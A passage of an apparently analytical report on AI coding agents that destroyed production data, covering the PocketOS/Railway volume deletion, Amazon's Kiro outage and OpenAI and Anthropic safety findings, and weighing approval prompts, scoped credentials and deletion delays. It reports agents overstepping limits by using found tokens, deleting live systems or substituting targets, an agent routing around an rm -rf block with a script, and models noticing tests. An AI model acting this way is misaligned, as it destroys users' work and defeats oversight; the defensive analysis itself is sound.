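The agent's program could have intercepted the command in each of the three cases, but it could not always have recognized the danger. `terraform destroy` is easy to spot and rare enough to go on a floor's list. `prisma migrate diff` looks like an inspection and usually is one. In Lemos's case, a rule could have matched the word `TRUNCATE` if the model proposed the command directly. If the command was inside the test code, the program received only a request to run the tests, which developers make many times a day.

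Recognizing the command would not have been enough, because the prompt also has to show that the database is live. The server's address and the variable's name may not show this, and in Lemos's project the name presumably contained the word "test". The contents of the database are better evidence, so a prompt could read, "This will empty 22 tables. Users last added records two minutes ago."

A program that produces this prompt has to read the same settings as the command, connect to the database and count the rows before it runs anything. The database tool can do this more easily than the agent's program because it has to work out the address anyway. Terraform would need information from outside the state file, such as when AWS created each resource and how much data the resource holds.

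All three developers would probably have refused if they had seen such a prompt. Grigorev had told the agent not to touch production. Lemos wanted data for local testing, so he would have had reason to object to a prompt naming a server that wasn't on his computer. The Supabase developer had allowed changes to the live database and might have approved a vague request to "update the schema", but was unlikely to approve one to erase every user and review. The three losses count as preventable only with a minimum requirement of this kind.

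### Withholding credentials and protecting the database

A floor has to recognize each dangerous command, but an agent that can't log in to production can't damage it, whatever command it runs. The table compares these safeguards with deletion protection, a setting that makes the provider reject requests to delete a database until someone turns the setting off.

| Case | Prompt with the command only | Prompt that identifies the live data | No production credentials | Deletion protection |
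|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | No, Grigorev had already agreed | Probably | Yes, but the agent would have needed a separate AWS account | Yes, for the database |
| Opus 5 and Supabase | Probably not | Yes, if the floor covered `migrate diff` | Yes | No |
| Lemos | Probably not | Probably | Yes | No |

Withholding credentials does best in the table, but it is hard to do because credentials can be left within an agent's reach by accident. Wisp's agent got its access from a file someone had forgotten to delete, and Lemos's from a setting meant to hold a test address. Nobody seems to have decided to let either agent change production. To keep an agent out, a team therefore has to search its project folders for live connection strings, including folders no longer in use. Codex's default sandbox offers some protection if the team misses one. With network access off, Lemos's tests could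 not have reached Neon unless he had approved a connection.

Some tasks need access to production. If the agent only has to inspect the live database, it can use a read-only account, which would have made Wisp's command fail. The Supabase developer wanted the agent to make repairs, which required write access, but the agent could have made and tested them on a copy first.

Grigorev's agent was deploying a website to the same AWS account that held the course platform. He told Rootly that he would use separate accounts for development and production if he had a team, but that this was too much work for one person. He moved the new site into its own Terraform project and kept the single account. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and added nightly backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He argues for isolation partly because of a story he saw on Twitter, in which Codex was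 blocked from running `rm -rf` and wrote a Python script that did the same thing.

Deletion protection is much easier to set up, and Grigorev turned it on at AWS while he waited for his data. Had it been on earlier, it would have saved the database and probably its backups, although Terraform could still have deleted other parts of the platform and taken the site offline. Terraform has a similar setting, `prevent_destroy`, which rejects the whole plan if it would destroy a protected resource.

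Neither setting protects the data inside a running database. The provider doesn't count `DROP TABLE` or `TRUNCATE` as deleting the database, so deletion protection would not have helped Lemos or the Supabase developer.

An agent with enough rights can also turn off deletion protection, as Grigorev acknowledged. But that takes a separate request, which is a good candidate for mandatory confirmation, even under auto-approval, because it is rare, easy to recognize, and concerns a database that somebody has already marked as important. A prompt to "turn off deletion protection for the course database" would have made little sense to Grigorev while he was cleaning up duplicates.

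## The PocketOS deletion: a found token and one request to the hosting provider

In April 2026, an agent deleted the disk that held the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was supposed to be working on the company's test system. It deleted the disk with one web request to the hosting provider, Railway, using a token it had found on a developer's machine. In the previous cases, a wrong setting or a restored state file had sent a routine command to live data.

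The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the deletion on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway responded with a blog post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Railway agree about the request, the token and the missing safeguard, so this case is better documented than most. But only Crane describes the task, and Futurism cautioned that he relied heavily on the agent's explanation, which is weak evidence of why it acted.

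### Nine seconds, then two days

According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, it was doing a routine job in staging, PocketOS's testing copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request. Railway removed the volume and its attached backups, in nine seconds by Crane's account.

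The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent came to use the ID of a production volume.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which got the software running again but without the reservations or sign-ups made since. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

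Railway then recovered the missing data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Those 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch, about two days after the deletion. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler (2026), for *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay arose because a support engineer believed someone was already working on the ticket. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and his post quotes Cooper's reply that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", so it is unclear when Cooper understood how serious the problem was.

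### Conflicting reports

Early articles, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), describe a permanent loss because they appeared before the recovery. The site corrected this days later in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). On 4 May, Chandler still attributed the recovery to the old backup, though the same article quotes the spokeswoman saying that Railway had restored the data.

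The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane posted the next day that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and both Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* give the same date, though Leib's article puts it a day later. Tom's Hardware dates Crane's message about the recovery to Monday 27 April, while Leib dates it to Sunday. This difference is probably due to time zones, since a message posted on Sunday evening in the United States would carry Monday's date in Europe.

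Cape Argus (2026) reported that PocketOS used Cursor to book cars for customers, but the company used it to develop its software. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misread task, but in Crane's account the agent understood the task and then did something outside it.

The same summary and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both report a 30-hour outage. Crane's 30 hours was how long he had been waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover anything. His customers were already working with the old backup by then, so the full outage was shorter than that. The disruption lasted longer because the recent data was missing for about two days.

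Crane does not name the Cursor setting he used, so it is harder to establish whether Cursor was running commands without approval. His complaint that there was "no confirmation step" is about Railway. According to the Cursor forum thread *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, Cursor 2.0 offered three choices: Ask Every Time, Run in Sandbox and Run Everything.

With Ask Every Time, somebody at PocketOS would have had to approve the request. With Run in Sandbox, the sandbox should have blocked the request if it worked as Cursor described in November 2026, when the default list of reachable sites didn't include Railway. Run Everything is the simplest explanation, but someone may instead have opened the sandbox's network access or clicked "approve", so auto-approval is probable but not proven.

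Crane mentions Plan Mode only when he criticizes Cursor's marketing, and he doesn't say that his own Cursor was in that mode. A Railway customer asking for advice in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* had read that it was, perhaps because someone mistook the criticism for a description of Crane's setup.

### A deletion in the form of a web request

The agent sent the request with `curl`, a common program for calling online services. The command included Railway's address, the token, and the instruction to delete the volume, `mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`.

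Railway's interface uses GraphQL, a format in which every request goes to the same address and the text inside the request determines what happens. Railway's *Public API* suggests a first test request, `query { me { name email } }`, which returns the user's name and email address. This request uses the same program and method as the deletion, so a network rule that filters by address or method either allows both or blocks both. To distinguish them, a check has to read the text of the request and account for what Railway's operations do.

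Cursor's protection against automatic file deletion did not apply, because the agent's request contained no command such as `rm` and deleted nothing on the developer's computer. The volume's ID, a string of letters and digits, did not show whether it belonged to staging or production.

The instructions that Crane quotes also had a gap, because they covered Git commands and deleting a disk at a hosting provider isn't one. The rule the agent cited prohibited destructive Git commands, such as overwriting a project's shared history, unless the user had requested them. A person would understand that the rule's purpose extends to deleting a disk, and the agent made the same connection in its message afterwards, but no program enforced the rule.

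### A domain token with authority over everything

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains. He wrote that Railway had not warned him that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He concluded that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited rights.

That claim is too strong, because Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that existed at the time and says this one had the widest scope available. He also concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the job needed.

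But Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is also doubtful. Railway limits where its ordinary tokens work, such as in one workspace or one environment, but its documentation describes no way to limit which operations they can perform.

| Token | Where it works | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach | Yes |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if PocketOS's project was in it |
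| Project token for staging | The staging environment | No |
| Project token for production | The production environment | Apparently yes |

Crane's token probably managed the live service's domains, in which case a staging token wouldn't have worked. A production token would have worked, but it would apparently have allowed the same deletion. He needed a token that could only change domains. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, announced finer control of this sort in *Securing non-human identities*, letting administrators narrow a token's permissions and the resources they apply to.

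Railway has a fourth option, OAuth, in which a user logs in through a browser and grants an outside application specific permissions. Railway's connector for coding agents uses this method, so the agent gets short-lived tokens and leaves none on the disk. Abdelwahab writes that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but the connector would not have restrained this agent, which could have ignored it and used the token in the file.

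A token can also bypass protections that apply to people. When Railway let companies require two-factor login for all their staff, existing tokens continued to work, according to Releasebot's *Railway Release Notes*. This is normal, because an automated script can't type in a code from a phone, but it means that anyone who finds a token, including an agent, needs nothing else to use it.

### Backups that disappeared with the disk

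PocketOS had recent backups, but they belonged to the volume that the agent deleted. Railway's *Backups* describes these as incremental and "copy-on-write". Each backup records the disk's current state, and Railway keeps the old version of a block of data only when that block later changes. If a database occupies 100 GB and 2 GB of it changes after the backup, the backup takes up about 2 GB of its own and shares the other 98 GB with the live disk.

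This makes frequent backups practical, and they are good for undoing a mistake in the data, such as a faulty update, but they are a poor defence against losing the disk. Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but Crane found the warning only after the deletion. Railway now tells customers, in a guide to the widely used database program Postgres, that volume backups do not protect against deleting the volume, and recommends exporting the data separately for that purpose.

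Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a different design, in which one of its storage services keeps backups independently of the volume, so a customer can restore them after deleting the volume. Railway customers had asked for something similar. Some months before the incident, tlonny wrote in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* that they often wiped test volumes and worried about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too.

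Railway also kept "disaster backups" in another location in case of a fire or hardware failure, even for customers who hadn't set up any backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't make clear whether Railway restored those backups or the disaster copy, but Cooper mentioned both kinds in his statement to ABC News.

Customers could not have counted on Railway to recover deleted data. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* having deleted the wrong production volume with the same `volumeDelete` request, apparently without an agent. The post asked for any copy Railway might have, and a Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The employee didn't mention disaster backups, and the thread closed without a reported recovery.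 Crane got his data back after a post drew millions of views and he spoke directly with the chief executive.

### Who was responsible

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that failed, but he blamed Railway more, arguing that its faults were architectural and put every customer with production data at risk. His main complaints were that Railway's API deleted a volume without confirmation, that tokens had too much authority, and that the backups were deleted along with the volume. All three were substantially correct, though he overstated the one about tokens. The exchange of 13 April strengthens the first complaint, because it shows that at least one Railway employee knew the API request was unprotected and could explain how it differed from the dashboard.

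Railway's defence was that its interface did what the customer's credentials allowed. Automatic scripts rely on this, as Abdelwahab points out, and a provider can't tell whether a request comes from a script, a person or an agent. Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called a "legacy endpoint", an older route into the system without the delay that Railway used elsewhere. The route was less obscure than "legacy" suggests, since customers were using it and Railway's staff treated it as a documented operation when they answered antjanlaban.

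Readers of Tom's Hardware faulted PocketOS for relying on too few backups and not isolating staging from production. Accused of letting the agent into production, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site. That distinction offers little protection in practice, because a token in a plain text file is available to the agent whether or not anyone intended it to be.

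The criticism about backups is the fairest, because PocketOS could have kept an independent daily copy, which would have reduced the missing data from three months to a day. The criticism about staging is only partly right. PocketOS had a separate staging environment and the agent was working in it, but the separation failed because the same token also worked in production. Railway had done little to make that visible.

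Cursor's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge because the run mode is unknown. If PocketOS had chosen Run Everything, the agent ran without checks at the user's request, although Crane could still object that Cursor sells a product with no minimum protection. If some other mode was on, the request got through a check that should have stopped it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time of its second article.

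### What Railway and Cursor changed

Within days, Railway changed its API so that a `volumeDelete` request starts a 48-hour waiting period instead of deleting the volume immediately. Deletions through the dashboard already had this waiting period. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, cites the incident as the reason for the change. Railway now emails the owner a link to restore the volume and also delays deleting the backups.

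Cooper promoted another feature, Guardrails, as relevant to the incident. Railway (2026) had announced it three weeks before the deletion. Guardrails would not have helped, because at the end of April its only two policies let administrators stop other staff from creating public web addresses and public network connections.

Progress on tokens and backups has been slower. In August 2026, an answer to dimau in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* confirmed that Railway still had no read-only tokens. It recommended telling the agent to ask before destructive actions, the kind of written instruction that had already failed at PocketOS. Replying to document8n's request for advice, Railway promised to separate backups from volumes. In mid-May it added point-in-time recovery for Postgres, which can return a database to a chosen earlier moment, but in November its documentation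 still carried the warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

Cursor made several relevant changes during the year but didn't publicly link them to PocketOS. Since 1 October, users can require approval before the agent reads files outside the project folder. This might have kept the agent from finding the token, but only if the file containing it was outside that folder. Crane calls the file unrelated to the task, which doesn't establish where it was. The setting is off by default and doesn't apply in Run Everything.

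The automatic reviewer that Cursor introduced in May would have had a better chance of stopping the deletion. It compares each proposed command with the user's current request, and a deletion at the hosting provider would stand out in a staging repair. However, Cursor runs any command on the user's allowlist without review, so the deletion would have bypassed the reviewer if the user had allowed `curl`. In *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor tells users to treat the feature as a convenience, not a security boundary.

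### A confirmation floor in Cursor

Cursor could have intercepted the command, since it received the full text before running it. It could also have recognized the danger, but only with broader built-in checks than today's products have. A rule for Railway could look for the word `volumeDelete`, which appeared in the command. But each hosting provider has its own names for such operations, so Cursor would have to maintain a separate list for each one. If the agent had put the request in a script, Cursor would have had to read the script too.

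A broader rule could require approval the first time an agent uses a credential that the user hasn't given it. The agent had taken a token from a file unrelated to its task and was about to send it to an outside service, so this rule would have caught the request without being specific to Railway. It would also interrupt a fair amount of legitimate work, since agents often read keys from settings files to run a program, but one prompt per credential might be tolerable.

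The prompt would then have to explain the consequences. Otherwise, Crane would have seen a volume ID and perhaps a line from the agent about fixing a problem in staging. He might have refused because he had not requested a deletion, but he might also have approved it, thinking the disk was a disposable test copy. To tell him more, Cursor would have had to query Railway to find out which service used the volume, which it could have done with the same token. He would almost certainly have refused if the prompt had said that the disk held the production database.

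A floor in Cursor therefore satisfies all four questions only if it recognizes the request and looks up the volume before prompting the user. If the prompt shows only the command, the answers to the last two questions are uncertain.

### A floor at Railway

Railway was in a much better position to check the deletion. Every volume deletion has to pass through its servers, whether the agent uses `curl`, a script or some other program, so rewording the command doesn't evade the check. Railway also knew which operation it had received, which project and environment the volume belonged to, and which service was using it. It could have asked Crane to confirm the deletion in a message that named the production database, and Crane would surely have said no. The answer to all four questions is yes, provided that the message reaches a person and that only a person can answer it.

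That condition rules out some obvious designs. If Railway had replied to the first request with "Send this again with `confirm: true`", the agent could have used the token to send a second request a moment later. Crane proposed that Railway make users type the volume's name, as many dashboards do, but an agent can look up the name with the token and supply it. Either step may give the model another chance to notice the word "production", but it does not stop a model that goes ahead anyway.

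| Safeguard at Railway | Could the agent have defeated it with the token? | Likely result for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Second request with the same token | Yes | The same loss, unless the model reconsidered |
| Typing the volume's name | Yes | The same loss, unless the model reconsidered |
| Approval on a phone | No | No deletion |
| A token limited to domains | No | No deletion |
| 48-hour delay | No, if the token can't shorten it | An outage until someone restored the volume |

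Crane also suggested approval by text message or email. Either works if the agent can't read the messages. More people now give agents access to their mailbox, and an agent that can open the confirmation email can follow its link. Railway's restoration link doesn't have this weakness, because it can only cancel a deletion.

Mandatory approval can also delay automatic scripts. A company might create a test environment every night and delete its volumes every morning, and those deletions would wait until someone was awake to approve them. Railway could require approval only for production volumes, which scripts have little reason to delete.

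### Why a delay works without a question

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletion doesn't require anyone's approval, so it isn't a confirmation floor. The script or agent gets a normal reply and carries on, while the data stays on Railway's servers until the period ends. Someone only has to notice before then that the database is gone, which is far easier than recognizing a risky command. The safeguard therefore doesn't depend on a well-worded confirmation prompt or on a tired person reading it.

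Crane noticed within minutes. With the delay in place, he could have restored the volume on Friday afternoon, and his customers would have had their reservations on Saturday morning. The live service would still have gone down for a while, which refusing the approval prompt would have prevented, but the delay would have reduced two days of missing data to perhaps an hour.

The waiting period protects data from an agent with a powerful token only if the agent can't end it early. Railway offered no way to do that without contacting staff, as a customer learned in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*. This annoyed the customer, because the deleted volume still counted towards their storage limit and they couldn't deploy a replacement for two days. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw the volumes still listed, assumed that the deletions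 had failed, and kept repeating them.

The two-day period could also end before anyone notices the deletion. If a volume were deleted on a Friday afternoon, a company that closes for the weekend could return on Monday to find the data gone.

The delay also covers only one way of destroying the data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in May 2026 after accidentally replacing a production volume. The reply distinguished deleting a volume, which starts the 48-hour period, from wiping it, which apparently does not. An agent that logs in to the database and drops its tables doesn't trigger the delay either, because the volume still exists.

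## Production systems deleted or rebuilt when a small repair was asked for

The PocketOS agent deleted a disk to fix a credential problem, but it seems to have mistaken the disk for part of the test system. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly decided to fix a fault in a cloud service by deleting the environment the service ran in and building a new one. Kiro apparently deleted what it intended to delete, so resolving a path or checking a connection string would not have exposed the mistake.

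### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched its coding agent Kiro in July 2025. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro change the system behind Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. An environment is the set of servers, settings and permissions that a service runs in, so deleting it normally takes the service offline until the replacement works.

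The original fault may have been small. @IT calls it a minor bug, but its article is a summary of Docker's series. The Financial Times says only that the engineers allowed "certain changes". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

Amazon said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It told the Financial Times that the affected area was in mainland China.

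TechTarget dates the newspaper's report to 19 February 2026 and Amazon's public reply to the next day. The two sides disagree on several points:

| Point | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | "User error", in the form of a misconfigured role |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Approval | The engineers did not get a second person's approval | Kiro asks before acting by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
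| An earlier outage | Another Amazon tool, Q Developer, was involved | It did not affect a customer-facing service |

Amazon made the remark about Kiro's default to the Financial Times but left it out of its published reply. It also seems to have hardened its position on the earlier outage, first telling the newspaper that "both instances" were user error, then writing that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier event disrupted only an internal system.

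Amazon told the Financial Times that its AI tools' involvement in the outages was a "coincidence", conceding that they were involved. In its published reply, it didn't dispute that Kiro chose the deletion. Amazon's claim was therefore narrower than The Decoder's summary, which said the company denied any connection between the outages and its AI tools.

The two explanations are compatible. An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. A role with too many permissions explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, and Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But the role does not explain why Kiro considered deletion a suitable repair, a judgment the engineer would also have had to make.

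Each side also had reasons to stress the facts that supported its account. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some employees doubted the tools were useful while Amazon was pressing 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week.

### Why deletion can look like a repair

Replacing a broken system is often sensible. If a test server has a damaged software package, an engineer might need an hour to find the fault but only five minutes to delete the server and create a new one from a written description, which also removes the fault.

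On a live service, the same plan causes an outage for customers immediately. The written description may also omit a setting that somebody changed by hand, so the new environment may not work when it starts. Amazon has not publicly explained why Cost Explorer took as long as it did to return.

A model may favor replacement because so much technical writing recommends it, and because agents often work in disposable containers, where starting again loses nothing. @IT reports that Replit's agent also considered recreating the database tables the "cleanest fix". This account of its motive is doubtful, since the agent mentioned panic in its own messages, but the tables were deleted and replaced with empty ones.

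### Whether a prompt would have stopped Kiro

Amazon says Kiro requests authorization by default, so it could have stopped the deletion before it ran. It could also have recognized the danger, since deleting an environment is an explicit operation. AWS ran both the agent and the cloud service that received the request, so it could have checked whether customers were using the environment.

Nobody has published what the engineer saw. "Without intervention" suggests that Kiro ran under some form of auto-approval, but the employee may have been speaking loosely. The engineer may instead have approved a vague request to repair the service, or a specific request to delete the environment. Someone who believes that their role can't touch production might approve even the specific request, assuming that the deletion would affect only test resources or that AWS would reject it.

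A useful prompt would therefore have to correct that belief: "This will delete the live environment for Cost Explorer in this region. Customers will lose the service until a new one is ready." An engineer who had asked for a small repair would almost certainly have refused, so the outage counts as preventable with that prompt. If the prompt were only a request to "delete and recreate the environment", the third answer would be no and the fourth would be uncertain.

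The engineer's access still mattered more than any prompt. If the engineer's role had been narrower, AWS would have rejected the deletion regardless of what Kiro decided or the engineer approved. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the user, with the same permissions. A separate role for the agent, limited to the changes a repair normally needs, would have protected the service even if the engineer's own role was misconfigured.

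### A second person's approval

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training. The Financial Times reported that a second person's approval was already normal for such changes, so the new rule seems to have formalized an existing practice.

The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) describes the two-person sign-off as something Kiro itself normally requires, while the Financial Times describes it as a practice for engineers. If the Financial Times is correct, other companies that use Kiro have to set up this protection themselves.

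A colleague is in some ways a better judge than the engineer, having not spent the past hour on the fault and having little to gain from finishing quickly. But Amazon refers to review of production *access*, which may not include each action. If a colleague approves access for a bug fix and the agent then uses it to delete the environment, nobody has reviewed the deletion. Requiring a second approval for each destructive action would prevent unreviewed deletions, but an engineer repairing an outage at 3 a.m. would have to wake someone up.

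A Codex user reported that a request to reboot a server ended with the destruction of system services and containers, the isolated packages in which many programs run. It's unclear from this one account whether the agent destroyed them as an intended repair or by accident. Either way, an ordinary reboot doesn't involve removing services or containers, so an approval prompt for those actions would have been rare, and the user would have had good reason to refuse it.

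### What OpenAI found before releasing GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 9 July, contains better evidence about how models come to take such actions. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, by replaying past coding sessions:

1. It took real sessions from inside OpenAI and stopped each one partway through.
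2. It had each model continue from the same point, while another model simulated the output of the commands.
3. An automatic monitor read the continuation, including the reasoning text that the model wrote before acting, and graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4.

Grade 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. This is close to the fourth question in this report, because users would refuse such an action if they understood it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached grade 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. Grade 3 also includes uploading private data and disabling monitoring systems, so the rate does not measure destruction alone.

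OpenAI attributes most of this behavior to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its assumption that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. The company suspects that greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributed, and it observed stronger effects when the standing instructions told the model to keep going. This is a problem for people who leave agents running overnight, since they may tell an agent "don't stop until it works" because nobody will be there to help. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model, especially during long tasks.

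In one internal session, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. It could not find them where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git project. When the user objected, it stopped and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

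A floor would probably have prevented this. The program could have intercepted the commands, and forced removal on a remote machine is recognizable if the commands name it. A prompt listing machines 5, 6 and 7 would also have let the user easily compare them with the three different machines named in the request. A user expecting to confirm three deletions might still have seen three and clicked "approve" without reading the numbers.

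The Decoder connected these findings to the `$HOME` deletions that users reported in the same month. The connection is fairly loose, because those deletions hit the wrong target by mistake, while in the virtual-machine case the model detected that it didn't have the machines the user had named and went ahead with others.

The replay method has limits. When OpenAI showed a model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so the simulations were convincing but distinguishable from real sessions. OpenAI's staff may also use the highest reasoning settings more than ordinary customers do, and OpenAI cautions against treating the results as a direct measure of risk outside the company.

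### Overreach inside Anthropic

Anthropic keeps an internal log of harmful actions by its agents. In March 2026 it disclosed three entries:

- An agent deleted remote Git branches, the lines of work on a shared server, after misinterpreting an instruction.
- An agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.
- An agent attempted migrations on a production database.

Anthropic calls all three "overeager", meaning the agent tried to help but did more than the user wanted. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. The distinction fits many of the cases in this report, but one incident can involve both. The PocketOS agent was overeager in using the token it found and mistaken about the disk.

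Anthropic also adapted several entries from the log as examples of what auto mode should block. The table's last column gives this report's view of what an approval prompt would need to include.

| Request or situation | What the agent tried to do | What a prompt would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete every remote branch that matched a pattern | That the branches are on the shared server, and who last used them |
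| "Cancel my job" | Delete the job with the most similar name | The job's owner |
| A deployment failed a safety check | Repeat it with a flag that skips the check | Which check failed, and why |
| A login failed during a task | Search settings files for other tokens | Which token the agent wants to use, and what it can access |

The first two requests are hard because the user did ask for a deletion or a cancellation, and only the scope was wrong. The user would readily approve a prompt that repeated their own words, such as "Delete old branches?" But an engineer who asked Kiro for a repair would have been surprised by any mention of deletion.

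These entries show that skilled engineers at the company that makes the agent have the same trouble as its customers. It is unclear how often this happens, because Anthropic published neither a total for the log nor a number of sessions to compare it with.

Anthropic has since given auto mode more specific rules. According to its release notes, the mode blocks `terraform destroy` and the equivalent commands in two similar tools unless the user asked to destroy that specific stack, a named group of cloud resources. It also blocks Git commands that discard uncommitted work unless the user asked for that. A rule like the one for `terraform destroy` would cover a case like Kiro's, because a user who asks for a bug fix hasn't asked to destroy a stack. It is less clear whether such a rule would cover Grigorev's loss, because he agreed to `terraform destroy` in the conversation but meant to delete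 only the duplicates.

### Training models to preserve a user's work

A developer can also try to make the model less likely to propose destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one method. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task, so it added a simulated user to the model's reinforcement learning. In this form of training, the model attempts many tasks and a program rewards desired behavior.

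Suppose the model's task is to rename a function throughout a project. Halfway through, the simulated user changes one of the same files, and the project's tests begin to fail. The model could run `git checkout -- orders.py`, which restores the last committed version of the file and wipes out the user's change. The tests might then pass, but the model would miss the reward for preserving the user's work. Working around the change would earn that reward, so training gradually makes the model more likely to do that.

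OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before proceeding. It then measured the result with a new test of whether models preserve users' changes. The vendor OwnYourAI reproduces the scores, which rise from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI reported these scores for the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026:

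| Model | Preserved the user's data | Preserved the data and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second column is necessary because a model that did nothing would preserve everything. If the scores are shares of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol lost data in about 17% of them, and in another 39% it kept the data but didn't complete the task. The tests are deliberately difficult, with conflicts planted in the project, so the failure rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

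Sol's slightly lower score may partly reflect a change in how OpenAI makes its models cautious. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but for GPT-5.6 it tried to train the caution into the model instead. The smaller models did worse, which matters to anyone who gives clean-up work to a cheaper model.

The training addresses only one kind of destruction, overwriting work inside a project. A model could learn to leave a colleague's edits alone and still decide to rebuild a cloud environment. OpenAI considered Sol's score strong, but in the replayed sessions Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that users would strongly object to. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model would not act as Kiro did.

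### Newer results from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. In replays of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, the monitor flagged Astra at grade 3 or above 34 times (about one task in 1,600) and Sol 73 times (about one in 740). Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test more often than Sol's did, and this awareness could have made Astra more careful than it would be in real use. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded the sessions where either model mentioned this.

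Not every category improved. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, the step that preceded the PocketOS deletion.

OpenAI also tested the models on office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. Without special instructions, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and Astra in none. When OpenAI added a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval, none of the four models tested took a destructive action.

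This is encouraging for confirmation in general, but the policy, like Lemkin's code freeze, is text that the model reads, and no program enforces it. The policy also showed no benefit for service disruption, the category closest to the Kiro outage. Sol's rate was 0.8% without the policy and 1.0% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

### What the agent does after a refusal

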